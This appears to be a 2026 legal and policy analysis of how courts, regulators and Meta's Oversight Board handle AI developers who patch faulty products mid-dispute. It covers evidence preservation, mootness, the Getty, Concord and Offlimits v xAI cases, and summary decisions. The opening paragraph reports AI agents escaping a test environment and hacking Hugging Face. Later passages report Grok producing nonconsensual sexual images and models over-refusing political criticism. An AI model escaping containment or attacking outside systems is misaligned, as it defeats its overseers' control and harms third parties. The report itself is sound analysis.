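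Arnold and Llerena doubt that the definition clearly covered even the July 2026 break-in, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If it did, the required report would have contained little more than a date and a brief summary. They list what outsiders would need to judge the event, including the prompts the agents received, how secure the test environment was, and how the models' safeguards differed from those in public products. Most of this information depends on records only OpenAI could have saved. Neither state's incident-reporting rules require a developer to keep the model itself.

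### Tesla's 2021 software update

US car regulators have already faced a manufacturer that changed a product remotely during an investigation. In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system after a series of crashes into stopped emergency vehicles. In September Tesla sent its cars a software update that helped them detect flashing emergency lights in the dark. On 12 October NHTSA wrote to Tesla to ask why it had not filed a recall, and reminded it that a manufacturer must file one if an over-the-air update addresses a safety defect.

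A recall puts a repair on the public record, even if the cars don't have to return to a garage. The manufacturer must file a public description of the defect and a chronology of how it came to light. Within weeks of the letter, Tesla filed a recall for a separate software fault in nearly 12,000 cars, which it had also corrected remotely.

The update didn't end the Autopilot inquiry. NHTSA upgraded it in June 2022, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add more safeguards against driver inattention, though it disagreed with the agency's analysis. In April 2024 NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether that remedy worked, partly because cars that had received it had crashed. AI developers generally have no equivalent of the recall filing, so a developer that fixes a chatbot's dosage advice can usually decide whether to publicly describe the fault.

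### What it costs to keep a copy

Developers have good reasons not to leave a faulty product unchanged, most importantly that another patient may follow the same advice tomorrow. But they can save a copy of the old version before the fix ships, and this rarely needs to delay it. Blocking a phrase or editing the system prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the engineer only has to save the old text and settings. Fine-tuning produces a new set of weights and leaves the old set in place, but this evidence is often deleted in a later clean-up.

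Storing an old model's weights is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which costs roughly $40 a month at a cloud price of about two cents per gigabyte a month. Running the model again is much more expensive, but only during the tests. Logs are harder to keep because they accumulate with every conversation and may contain medical details. Keeping all of them for years would create a privacy problem. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests redacted versions for incident reports, with more complete logs available to investigators, and longer retention where serious incidents are more likely.

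Security is a more serious concern, because a copy of a model with a known dangerous flaw is worth stealing, and giving one to a regulator creates another place to steal it from. The developer could instead keep the copy offline and give the regulator a *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from the file. Changing the file would change the code, so the regulator could later confirm that the file was the same one without having stored it. The hash wouldn't prove that the developer had saved the right version, so the regulator would still need logs that identify the version the patient used.

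### Retired models

Some developers already keep old models for reasons other than evidence. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, past and future, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models, users' attachment to particular models, and the possibility that models have morally relevant interests. After retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying subscribers.

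Anthropic's promise would help an investigator who needed the weights of a named model. It doesn't cover the system prompts, filters and logs used with the model on a particular day, and it is less clear about whether it covers small retraining updates made under the same name. It is also a voluntary policy that Anthropic could change.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, while families were suing the company over suicides they linked to conversations with the model. OpenAI has a duty to preserve evidence for those lawsuits, regardless of its policy on retiring models. It still offered GPT-4o through its API at the time, but an expert who tested it there would not have been using the same product as the people who died, because ChatGPT added its own instructions and could draw on a user's earlier conversations.

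## What courts do when the behavior has already stopped

Even if a developer has kept the old version, it can argue that a court no longer has reason to examine it. In the blood-thinner case, the chatbot now sends people to a pharmacist, so an order to stop the dangerous advice would seem to change nothing. *Mootness* means that a case should end because nothing is left to decide. It matters most in US federal courts, because the Constitution limits them to live disputes.

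Under the *voluntary cessation* rule, US courts do not automatically end a case because the defendant has stopped the disputed conduct. Otherwise, a defendant could stop when sued, get the case dismissed, and then start again.

### What a US defendant has to show

The leading case is Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw (2000). Laidlaw's wastewater plant in South Carolina had exceeded the mercury limit in its permit 489 times, nearly always before an environmental group sued in 1992. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the company had closed the plant. The Court held that a defendant that has stopped its violations bears a heavy burden of making it "absolutely clear" that they could not reasonably be expected to recur. It sent the case back because the two sides disagreed about whether the closure was enough. The environmental group had pointed out that Laidlaw still held its permit.

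Nike met the burden in Already v. Nike (2013). It had sued a small shoe company, Already, for copying a sneaker, and Already had responded by asking the court to cancel Nike's trademark. Nike then promised in writing, unconditionally and irrevocably, never to sue Already over its existing shoes or close imitations of them, including future designs. The justices found it hard to imagine a shoe that would infringe the trademark but fall outside the promise, and Already had given no sign of planning one. They held that the case was moot and did not decide whether the trademark was valid.

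The government made a weaker promise in FBI v. Fikre (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, sued because the government had put him on the No Fly List, and it removed him during the case. An official declared that he would not go back on the list "based on the currently available information". The Court held unanimously that the case could continue even though he had been off the list for years, because the government might relist him if he did similar things in future.

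The heavy burden applies only if the defendant stops after the lawsuit begins. If the defendant stops earlier, the person suing has to show a real prospect of future harm to get an injunction. In Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment (1998), a manufacturer filed its overdue reports on hazardous chemicals after an environmental group warned that it would sue, but before the group sued. The Supreme Court held that the group had no right to bring the case, because nothing it asked for would remedy the earlier failure. The developer in the blood-thinner case patched the chatbot within a week, probably before any lawyer had drafted a complaint, so it might never have to prove that the fix will last.

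Claims for money are different because they concern harm that has already happened. No patch can undo the patient's four nights in hospital, and a court can still order the developer to pay for them. In Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski (2021), the Supreme Court held that a claim for nominal damages, typically one dollar, could go ahead even though a Georgia college had dropped the speech rules that two students were challenging. A damages claim can therefore produce a finding about a chatbot that the developer has since changed, unless the injured person settles first.

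Developers may worry that a patch will be treated as an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence largely prevents this by barring claimants from using a later repair to prove negligence or a defect. A judge may still admit the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible when the developer denies it. The rule exists so that people don't delay repairs for fear of losing in court. A developer can therefore fix the product at once, but under the rule on voluntary cessation, the fix alone won't get the whole case dismissed.

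### A filter that can be gone in an afternoon

Suppose the patient still takes the blood thinner, still uses the chatbot, and sues for an order requiring safe answers about missed doses. The developer adds a filter after the suit begins and asks the judge to dismiss the request.

An engineer could delete that filter in an afternoon. The developer might have a good reason to, because a filter on dosage questions also blocks nurses and pharmacists, who will complain. If the developer says only that it has no current plans to remove the filter, its position is close to the government's in Fikre, and the judge would probably let the case continue.

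The bad advice could also return without anyone choosing to bring it back. The developer might release a new model and forget to connect the filter, or retrain the old one for an unrelated purpose and weaken the fix. Laidlaw and the FBI could decide whether to resume their conduct. A developer may sincerely not want its chatbot to tell anyone to double a dose and still be unable to rule it out, so good intentions count for less here than in an ordinary case. It may also be unclear whether the behavior has stopped at all, since a run of clean tests only puts an upper limit on the failure rate.

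Retraining the model and withdrawing the old version would be stronger evidence that the behavior won't resume, because reversing those steps takes more than deleting a line of text. Destroying the old version would be stronger still, but it would also destroy the evidence for the damages claim. It would be better for the developer to keep the old version offline and promise not to release it.

The developer's best option is probably a promise like Nike's. It would have to cover current and future models and every product that uses them, and the patient would have to be able to enforce it. A developer could fairly object to freezing a safeguard forever, since medical advice changes, so the promise could permit any change that doesn't make the safeguard less effective. A company that intends to keep its fix gives up little by signing, and in return the request for an injunction ends.

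### Getty Images v Stability AI

A claimant can also drop a claim because the developer has patched the product, and the judge then never has to consider whether the fix is good enough. This happened in London in 2025, in a case that Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had brought against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty alleged that Stability had taken millions of its pictures from the web to train the model, and that the images the model generated infringed Getty's copyright.

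The trial ran through most of June 2025. Shortly before closing submissions, Getty abandoned several claims, including the one about outputs. The High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) explains that Stability had blocked the prompts that Getty said had produced the infringing examples, so Getty accepted that it had "substantially achieved" the relief it could have won on the outputs claim.

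Getty withdrew two other claims for different reasons. It dropped the claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and the claim about its database rights because that claim depended on the training and outputs claims. The outputs claim might have been difficult to win anyway, since English copyright law would have required Getty to show that an image reproduced a substantial part of a particular photograph. Dropping it may have been a sensible use of the trial's last days.

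The block covered only the prompts behind the examples in evidence. The judge, Joanna Smith, described Stability as an open-source company, and a block on its own services wouldn't affect downloaded copies of Stable Diffusion. In her account of the withdrawal, she mentions no promise by Stability to keep the block in place and no test of whether it worked.

Smith said that where to strike the balance between the creative and AI industries was of "very real societal importance", but that it was "no part of this court's task" to consider abandoned issues. Getty still had its claim that some images carried its trademarks, and about thirty pages of the judgment cover how the model came to generate imitation watermarks and how often. Getty won on trademarks for a few early examples and lost its remaining copyright claim, which was about the model itself. The court did not examine in similar depth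 whether the model's pictures infringed the copyright in Getty's photographs. A photographer with the same complaint would have to start again, without the findings that two and a half years of litigation might have produced.

Getty had expert lawyers, accepted this outcome freely, and got most of what it could have won on the point. The loss falls mainly on people who weren't in the case.

### Concord v Anthropic

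Music publishers including Concord and Universal sued Anthropic in October 2023, alleging that it had trained its Claude models on their song lyrics and that Claude reproduced them. Anthropic added measures, which both sides call guardrails, to stop Claude from giving out copyrighted text. The publishers say it did so only after they sued, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), a summary by a site that follows AI copyright cases.

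The publishers asked for a preliminary (temporary) injunction requiring Anthropic to keep the guardrails. They first asked in November 2023, but the Tennessee court where they had sued decided that it had no jurisdiction over Anthropic and sent the case to California without ruling on the request. Judge Eumi Lee heard argument in November 2024. She strongly recommended that the two sides agree on the guardrails, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation* (2024). They signed an agreement on 30 December, and she made it a court order three days later.

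The terms are set out in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025):

- Anthropic will keep its existing guardrails in its current models and products, and will apply guardrails to text input and output in new ones "in a manner consistent" with them.
- It may change how the guardrails work, provided that the change doesn't materially reduce their effectiveness.
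- While the case is pending, the publishers can notify Anthropic in writing that the guardrails are failing to stop their lyrics. Anthropic must investigate and give a detailed written answer, which either states when and how it will fix the problem or clearly states that it won't.
- The publishers can ask the court to step in quickly, and the court can enforce the agreement "by all lawful and appropriate means".

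Judge Lee then denied the request for an injunction about existing guardrails as moot because Anthropic had bound itself to keep them, much as Nike had bound itself not to sue. The guardrails had been in place during more than a year of argument, but that alone had not made the request moot.

The agreement doesn't say how to measure the guardrails' effectiveness, so the two sides could disagree about whether a change had materially reduced it. No independent body tests the guardrails, so the publishers have to look for failures themselves. The agreement also contains no finding that the guardrails work. It says only that Anthropic "asserts that it seeks to prevent" infringing outputs, and a separate clause says that nothing in the agreement should be read as an admission of fault.

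It left the rest of the lawsuit intact. The publishers had also asked the court to stop Anthropic from using their lyrics to train future models. Judge Lee refused in March 2025 because they hadn't shown that they would suffer irreparable harm while the case continued. In the same week, she dismissed their claims that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by Claude's users but allowed them to amend those claims, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers’ AI Copyright Suit* (2025) reported. *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a note by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, explains that the publishers then alleged that Anthropic was paid each time a user asked for their lyrics and again each time Claude supplied them. That allegation was enough for the claim that Anthropic profited from users' infringement to proceed.

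In March 2026 the publishers asked for a ruling that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both in training Claude and in its outputs. When Judge Lee heard the motion on 21 October, she suggested that Claude's "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, a defense to copyright infringement, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that at another hearing nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue. Separate claims over more than 20,000 songs failed in early November, but the publishers may amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

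Three years after the complaint, and nearly two after the agreement, the court was still working out what Claude had produced and whether it was lawful, a question the London court never reached. The question remained open because the publishers had settled only the part about keeping the guardrails and had kept their claims about past conduct.

### Offlimits v xAI

The Amsterdam District Court acted much faster in a case about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025 the social network X let users edit pictures with Grok, and many used it to make sexualized images of real people without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

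The companies restricted the feature during January, and regulators opened inquiries. Offlimits, a Dutch organization that fights online sexual abuse, went to court because it had concluded that regulators were moving too slowly, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*. The chronology comes from Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding van 26 maart 2026* (2026), the court's judgment in summary proceedings, a quick Dutch procedure for urgent cases:

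| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | By this date, xAI later says, safeguards against such images of real people are in place worldwide |
| 4 February | Offlimits demands in writing that the companies stop, and at first gets no answer |
| 24 February | It serves its lawsuit |
| 6 March | The companies' lawyers "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok still permits the images |
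| 9 March | The two sides meet. Afterwards, Offlimits gets Grok to produce a sexualized video from a photograph of a real person |
| 12 March | The court hears the case |
| 26 March | The court orders the ban |

The judge, E.A. Messer, treated the denial and the video as if they came on the same day, although the judgment's statement of facts dates the denial three days earlier. The difference matters little because the companies maintained their position at the hearing.

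Both sides told the court that they wanted to prevent such images, but they disagreed about whether the companies were doing enough and whether a court order was needed. Messer found problems in the companies' account even before she considered the video. The companies said that Grok could not generate sexual images of children, but also that no one could technically guarantee 100% compliance. They said that the January measures covered the chatbot on X and on its website, and she could not see why the standalone app was apparently left out.

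The judge held that the companies had not shown concretely enough that the measures worked, while Offlimits had shown that there were, "to say the least, justified doubts" (in translation). The companies didn't dispute Offlimits' statement that Grok had made the video without checking whether the person in it had consented. The timing raised "reasonable doubt" about the companies' firm claim that their measures were sufficient.

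xAI's side had an answer to the video. It had repeated Offlimits' prompts and Grok on X had refused them. Messer found this insufficient. The refusal could equally have come from a new block on those prompts, or from chance. The companies had also not tested prompts that mentioned the ages of minors, because making such images is illegal. That is an understandable reason, but it left them with little basis for saying that the images were impossible to produce.

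The companies also argued that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. Messer replied that a court can impose a ban without first deciding who is liable. xAI controls what Grok can do, so it is the right party to prevent unlawful images.

She banned xAI from generating or distributing sexual images in which people living in the Netherlands are undressed without their explicit consent, and from producing or distributing child sexual abuse material there. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok breaches the ban on undressing people. The companies must also explain to Offlimits in writing how they have complied. The penalty is €100,000 for each day of a breach. The judgment caps it at €10 million for each of three companies, so the total could reach €30 million after 100 days, though news reports generally gave a cap of €10 million.

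She added penalties, reasoning that the companies would never have to pay them if they had really made the images impossible to generate and distribute, "as they themselves maintain". Such an order costs a defendant nothing if its denial is true, so it is hard for the defendant to explain why its own assurance should be enough.

In Dutch summary proceedings, Offlimits only had to show that its case was plausible and urgent, and a full trial could later reach a different result. The companies had a reasonable complaint about timing, since they received the examples only the day before the hearing, but they had left the February demand unanswered until after Offlimits sued.

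No appeal or claim for penalties seems to have become public. The two sides could still disagree about how far the ban reaches. Offlimits (2026) says that it applies worldwide in practice, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a picture lives. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that had found explicit AI-generated images still on the Grok platform. That doesn't establish a breach of the Dutch order, which protects people living in the Netherlands. A voluntary pledge had evidently not satisfied everyone in Britain either. In July, the Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026).

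### Late tests and enforceable promises

The three developers had all taken steps before a judge ruled on their models' outputs, and the results were very different.

| | Getty v Stability | Concord v Anthropic | Offlimits v xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's fix | Blocked the prompts behind the examples | Guardrails on text input and output | Safeguards on images of real people and minors |
| Outside testing after the fix | None mentioned in the judge's account of the withdrawal | Publishers can report failures while the case lasts | Claimant tested three days before the hearing |
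| Ruling on the outputs | None, because Getty dropped the claim | Still pending in autumn 2026 | Provisional ban |
| What keeps the fix in place | No promise mentioned | Agreement that the court can enforce | Ban with daily penalties |

Offlimits won largely because it tested so soon before the hearing. If it had relied on images from early January, the companies could have answered that the January safeguards had since fixed the problem, and the judge would have had much less reason to doubt that. The companies could not give that answer about a video made three days before the hearing. The patient in the blood-thinner case should likewise ask the chatbot about missed doses again, in several wordings, just before going to court.

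Testing alone wouldn't have helped the music publishers much if Anthropic's guardrails were working well at the time. They were concerned about the next model, so they needed a promise that would also cover later models. They were well placed to get one because their request for an injunction was still before a judge who wanted the two sides to agree. Getty's lawyers could perhaps have asked Stability for something similar before they dropped the outputs claim.

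The Californian order gives Anthropic written notice of an occasional failure and a chance to fix it, whereas the Dutch order penalizes xAI for any day on which it breaches the ban. Any developer would find it difficult to comply perfectly with the Dutch order. If a safeguard let through one in a million prohibited requests, and users made a million of them a day, at least one would succeed on about 63% of days. However, Dutch law allows the court that set a penalty to reduce or cancel it if compliance proves impossible, and in practice someone has to discover the failure before anyone pays.

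For images that can seriously harm the person shown, the strict version still seems justified, because the companies can switch the feature off. It would suit the blood-thinner case poorly, because a developer facing a penalty for every wrong answer would probably stop its chatbot from discussing medicines at all, and people would lose good advice too. An order like the one in Concord would suit that case better, especially if it also set a maximum failure rate and required an independent tester to measure the rate on each new model, neither of which the Concord agreement does.

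## When a company concedes a case its oversight board has taken

When a company fixes a problem before its oversight board rules, the board has to decide what to do with the case. Meta's Oversight Board faced this question in one of its earliest cases, after one of Meta's automated systems wrongly removed a post about breast cancer.

In 2024 Meta added $30 million to the trust that funds the Oversight Board, enough to keep the Board running through 2027, according to the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The Board's rulings on posts bind Meta unless carrying them out could break the law, and Meta must respond publicly to the Board's advisory recommendations within 60 days. The Board can hear very few appeals. In 2024 it received 558,235 and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600.

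### The breast cancer post

In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a pink image on Instagram for Pink October, a breast cancer awareness campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. A *classifier*, a program trained to sort content into categories, detected nudity and removed the post. The company, then called Facebook, allowed nudity for breast cancer awareness, but its system had failed to recognize the words "Breast Cancer", written in Portuguese on the image.

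The user appealed to Facebook without success and then to the Board. After the Board chose the case and assigned it to a panel, Facebook looked at the case again, decided it had made a mistake, and restored the post. It announced this on 1 December in *Oversight Board Selects Case on Breast Cancer Symptoms and Nudity* (2020) and said it still welcomed the Board's review.

In its filings, Facebook asked the Board to decline the case as moot. The Board's charter lets people request a review "in instances where people disagree with the outcome of Facebook's decision", and Facebook argued that nobody disagreed any longer. It also wanted the Board to consider only whether the post should be up, not whether a person or a machine had taken it down.

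Facebook was right to restore the post immediately. The user got it back about two months before the Board ruled, and keeping health information offline just to preserve a disagreement would have been perverse. The Board welcomed the correction but continued with the case, and on 28 January 2021 it overturned the original removal.

### Why the Board went on

The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* gives several reasons, and they are not equally strong.

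Facebook's reading of the charter depends on when the disagreement has to exist, and the Board held that it has to exist only when the user exhausts Facebook's internal appeals. The charter's wording supports the Board, since the sentence is about when someone can submit a request and doesn't mention a company that changes its mind afterwards. (A US federal court would need a live dispute throughout, subject to the rule on voluntary cessation.) But the wording shows only that the Board was allowed to continue, and a body that decides a few dozen cases a year also needs a reason to take up a post that is already back online.

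The Board pointed out that irreversible harm had already occurred, because the post was meant for a campaign in October and Facebook restored it in December, after the campaign had ended. That is a good answer to any suggestion that Facebook had put everything right. But it is a weaker reason for the Board to rule than it would be for a court, because a court can award money for past harm and the Board can't.

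A ruling could do more for other users, because Facebook had committed to applying the Board's decisions to "identical content with parallel context". That would protect people who posted the same image for the same purpose, but only if Facebook had the technical and operational capacity to act. Four weeks after the decision, it reported only that it had started. A campaigner who used eight different photographs would not have benefited, and the classifier could have removed that post for the same reason as before.

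The Board also held that the user was entitled to a hearing and a full explanation. This reasoning is slightly circular, because the Board based the entitlement partly on its own choice to take the case. The explanation was probably the most useful part of the decision. Facebook had said little more in its public announcement than that it removed the post in error. The Board established that the removal was entirely automated and that the classifier had missed the text. It also found that Instagram's guidelines didn't mention the exception for breast cancer awareness. Facebook had quoted those guidelines to the user, who could reasonably have concluded that the removal was correct.

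No one could have seen any of that from the restored post. Restoring it also didn't change the classifier, much as blocking one patient's question about blood thinners wouldn't change the chatbot's other answers. The Board could recommend changes to the classifier, the appeals process and the guidelines only because it kept the case.

The Board's most convincing reason was independence. If Facebook could end a case by correcting an error the Board had pointed out, the Board would become part of the company's internal appeals process. Facebook could also choose which cases led to a decision by conceding those likely to expose an embarrassing fault and defending those it expected to win. The published decisions would then make its moderation look better than it was.

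Meta decided that it had been wrong in 32 of the 50 cases the Board shortlisted in 2022, according to the Oversight Board's *2022 Annual Report*. If every concession ended a case, the Board would have lost almost two-thirds of that year's shortlist. Meta could fairly reply that the Board is doing its job if its questions alone get mistakes corrected. But in the breast cancer case, Facebook noticed its mistake only because of the Board's process. Facebook's own appeals had therefore failed, and the Board would not have examined why if it had ended its review at that point.

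### Summary decisions

The 2021 ruling let the Board continue with a conceded case, but the Board didn't have time to write a full decision on each one. In the period covered by its first annual report, it shortlisted 130 cases, and Meta admitted a mistake in 51 of them, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Meta’s ‘high error rate’ concerns oversight body*. The same report describes the Board's first 20 cases, so most of those 51 corrections probably never led to a published decision. By February 2023, Meta had corrected about 80 decisions in total, mostly by restoring posts, as Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will take on more cases and make decisions faster* (2023) reported.

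That month the Board announced a compromise, the *summary decision*, for cases in which Meta reverses itself after the Board has raised them. The Board said that information about the original error could help researchers and civil society groups, according to Fortune's *Meta's Oversight Board promises to make faster Facebook and Instagram moderation decisions* (2023). A panel of members approves a summary decision, whereas a standard decision needs a majority of the whole Board. A summary decision is binding, but it sets no precedent and the public can't submit comments.

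Summary decisions quickly became about half of the Board's output. The figures for their first two years come from the 2024 report and the Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report* (2024):

| Year | Standard | Expedited | Summary | Total | Share that were summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 22 | 2 | 29 | 53 | 55% |
| 2024 | 32 | 2 | 31 | 65 | 48% |

That makes 60 summary decisions out of 118. The Oversight Board has continued to issue them in 2026, including one about five posts that used slurs in a positive or self-referential way.

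Meta's rate of reversal before review was 39% in the first reporting period and 64% in 2022. The Board called the first figure a "high error rate". It looks for difficult and important cases rather than taking a random sample, so these figures don't measure how often Meta's decisions are wrong overall. They are more worrying as a measure of Meta's appeals process. Users normally have to exhaust that process before they can go to the Board, so Meta had probably already had a chance to find the mistake in most of these cases.

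For the people affected, a quick reversal can matter much more than a careful judgment. One of the Oversight Board's first summary decisions concerned a post that compared an identifiable woman to a truck. People had viewed the post more than two million times and reported it more than 500 times, and Meta had left it up. A standard decision can take 90 days, and it would have made no sense to leave the post online that long so the Board could explain why it should come down. A short decision also leaves the Board more time for cases where Meta and the user still disagree.

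The compromise is clearly better than leaving a correction unpublished, which seems to have been the usual result before 2023, but it lacks much of what a full decision provides. The full decision in the breast cancer case followed 24 public comments, and the Board could rely on its reasoning in later cases. About half of the Board's decisions in 2023 and 2024 set no such precedent.

Conceding also gives Meta some influence over how closely the Board examines a mistake, because it makes a short decision more likely. The Board keeps some control, since under its bylaws it "may" choose a summary decision when Meta concedes, and the 2021 ruling suggests that it could still write a full one. A full decision would make sense when Meta keeps conceding the same kind of mistake.

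### Fifteen more breast cancer posts

Removing breast cancer posts turned out to be a mistake of that kind. Meta acted on the 2021 decision that July by improving how Instagram uses text to recognize posts about breast cancer. In the 30 days from 25 February 2023, the change sent human reviewers an extra 2,500 posts that the old system would have removed, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025). Meta reported another 1,000 for 21 March to 18 April.

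These benefits reached many people, and they came from a case that Facebook had wanted the Board to drop. But the two periods overlap by a week, so some posts may be counted twice. The figures also count the posts sent to reviewers, not the posts that reviewers left up.

The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) is a summary decision about 15 breast cancer posts that Meta wrongly removed. Users in 11 countries published the posts in October and November 2024. Six had illustrations of symptoms and encouraged people to examine themselves, five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four told personal stories of the disease. Meta restored all 15 after the Board asked about them.

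Whether Meta had fixed the 2021 fault depends on how broadly one defines it. The company had at least made its classifier less likely to overlook text in images, and the Board counts its recommendation on that point as implemented. But four years later, Meta's systems were still removing permitted posts about breast cancer, and its appeals process was still failing to catch the mistakes.

Fifteen mistakes don't show how common the problem is unless we also know how many posts there were about breast cancer. In 2021 the Board had recommended that Meta measure its error rate by continuously auditing a representative sample of its automated removals. The Board considers that Meta never addressed this recommendation, because Meta treated it as part of the one about text in images.

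Meta also declined to guarantee that a person would review every appeal about nudity, saying that human reviewers already handle most of them except when it is short of capacity. The Board acknowledged that any system at this scale will make some errors, but wrote that commitments to both the audit and human review now seemed necessary.

Meta responded the same day. In *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025), the company welcomed the decision, admitted the fifteen errors and said there would be no further updates. A full decision might not have achieved more, since Meta can decline recommendations in any format, but it would at least have allowed the public to comment and given the Board a precedent to cite next time.

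An oversight board for chatbots would need this kind of audit even more, because a patch is much harder to check than a restored post. If the board accepted a developer's concession and closed the case with a short decision, it might be relying on a patch that didn't work.

### Meta's rule changes in January 2025

Meta can also affect a pending case by changing the rules that the Board applies. On 7 January 2025, it announced that it was cutting fact-checking and easing limits on what users could say about subjects such as immigration and gender identity (Reuters, *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*). Meta presented the changes as a general move away from censorship, not as a response to particular appeals, but they affected cases that the Board was already considering.

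The Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) covers two of those cases. One video showed a woman confronting a transgender woman in a university bathroom, and the other showed a transgender girl winning a race. The captions described both transgender people as male, and Meta had left the posts up. In January, Meta deleted its hate speech policy's ban on statements denying that a protected group exists. The new rules also let reviewers allow calls to exclude people from bathrooms, which they previously had to refer to a specialist team first.

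The Board judged the posts under both the old and new versions of Meta's hate speech policy, reasoning that a post remains available after publication and that Meta applies its current rules to everything on the platform, however old. All members agreed that neither post broke the new version. A majority thought that neither had broken the old one, and a minority thought that both had.

The minority therefore believed that two posts had violated that policy until Meta changed it while the cases were open. If most members had agreed, the Board would have had to decide whether Meta must remove a post that broke the rules when it went up but no longer did. By also considering the old rules, the Board at least recorded how its members interpreted a ban that Meta had already deleted.

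The Board has some protection against changes like this because it also applies international human rights standards, which Meta can't rewrite. In another decision published that day, the Board found that posts showing South Africa's apartheid-era flag broke one of Meta's rules, but most members let them stay up on human rights grounds. Under the same approach, the Board could also require Meta to remove content that its rules allow, as a minority wanted in the gender identity cases.

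The Board first reacted mildly to the overhaul, saying that it "looked forward to working with Meta", according to Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal commentary. It was more critical in April, when it published decisions on 11 cases. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, it objected that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and had not disclosed whether it had first assessed their effect on human rights. It called for such an assessment, with progress reports every six months. It also gave Meta some credit for publishing, in the new policy, some exceptions that had previously existed only in internal guidance.

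None of this required Meta to undo the changes, since the Board can only advise on policy.

### The Board in 2026

This year the Board began reviewing some of Meta's decisions about whole accounts, under a pilot scheme. In June it upheld a permanent ban on a user who had repeatedly broken several of Meta's rules, according to the digital rights group SMEX (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reported that the Board also raised concerns about due process in how Meta disables accounts.

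The Oversight Board can make binding decisions about AI-generated posts on Meta's platforms, but not about the models that generate them. In September, in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, it overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake video of a British local politician, because the video contained hate speech against refugees. The Board also wants Meta to prioritize reports about AI content, according to Bell's (2026) *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*.

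Meta's Oversight Board can only publish research and advice on AI models themselves. In July it released a study of ten commercial models from six providers. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries that restrict speech, compared with 14% for countries with stronger protections, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions* (2026). In October, the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) described new research on how companies should use language models to moderate content.

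The Oversight Board would like to work with other technology companies, but it acknowledged in its five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, that no other platform had yet set up similar oversight. Meta still supports the model publicly. In March, the company's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) called the model "industry-leading" and reported that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations.

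The Board also comments on Meta's mistakes when it has no case to decide. On 20 October, its co-chairs criticized Meta for removing an Instagram account of the No Kings protest movement before the US midterm elections, and for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during an election there. The co-chairs also asked why Meta had not resolved the No Kings error much sooner (Oversight Board, 2026). After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board had asked Meta for a measurable way to evaluate its work on elections. The co-chairs complained that Meta still publishes counts of its activity, such as how many accounts it removes, but no figures on how well its enforcement works.

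## Rewording the developer's own safety rules after an alleged breach

When Meta relaxed its hate speech policy while cases were pending, its Oversight Board could still apply human rights standards that Meta could not change. A court applying California's law on the most advanced AI models has far fewer outside standards to use, because the law requires each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework but leaves most of its content to the developer. A developer accused of breaking its framework can therefore respond by explaining what the framework requires or by rewriting it.

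### A standard that the developer writes

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its requirement to have a safety framework applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are roughly risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

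The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company sets capability thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. But the law doesn't set any thresholds or prescribe any safeguards.

There are good reasons for this. The large developers had already written frameworks voluntarily, and they know their models better than legislators do. Thresholds the legislature fixed in 2025 might well be obsolete by now. SB 53 also gives legal force to promises that companies could previously drop at will.

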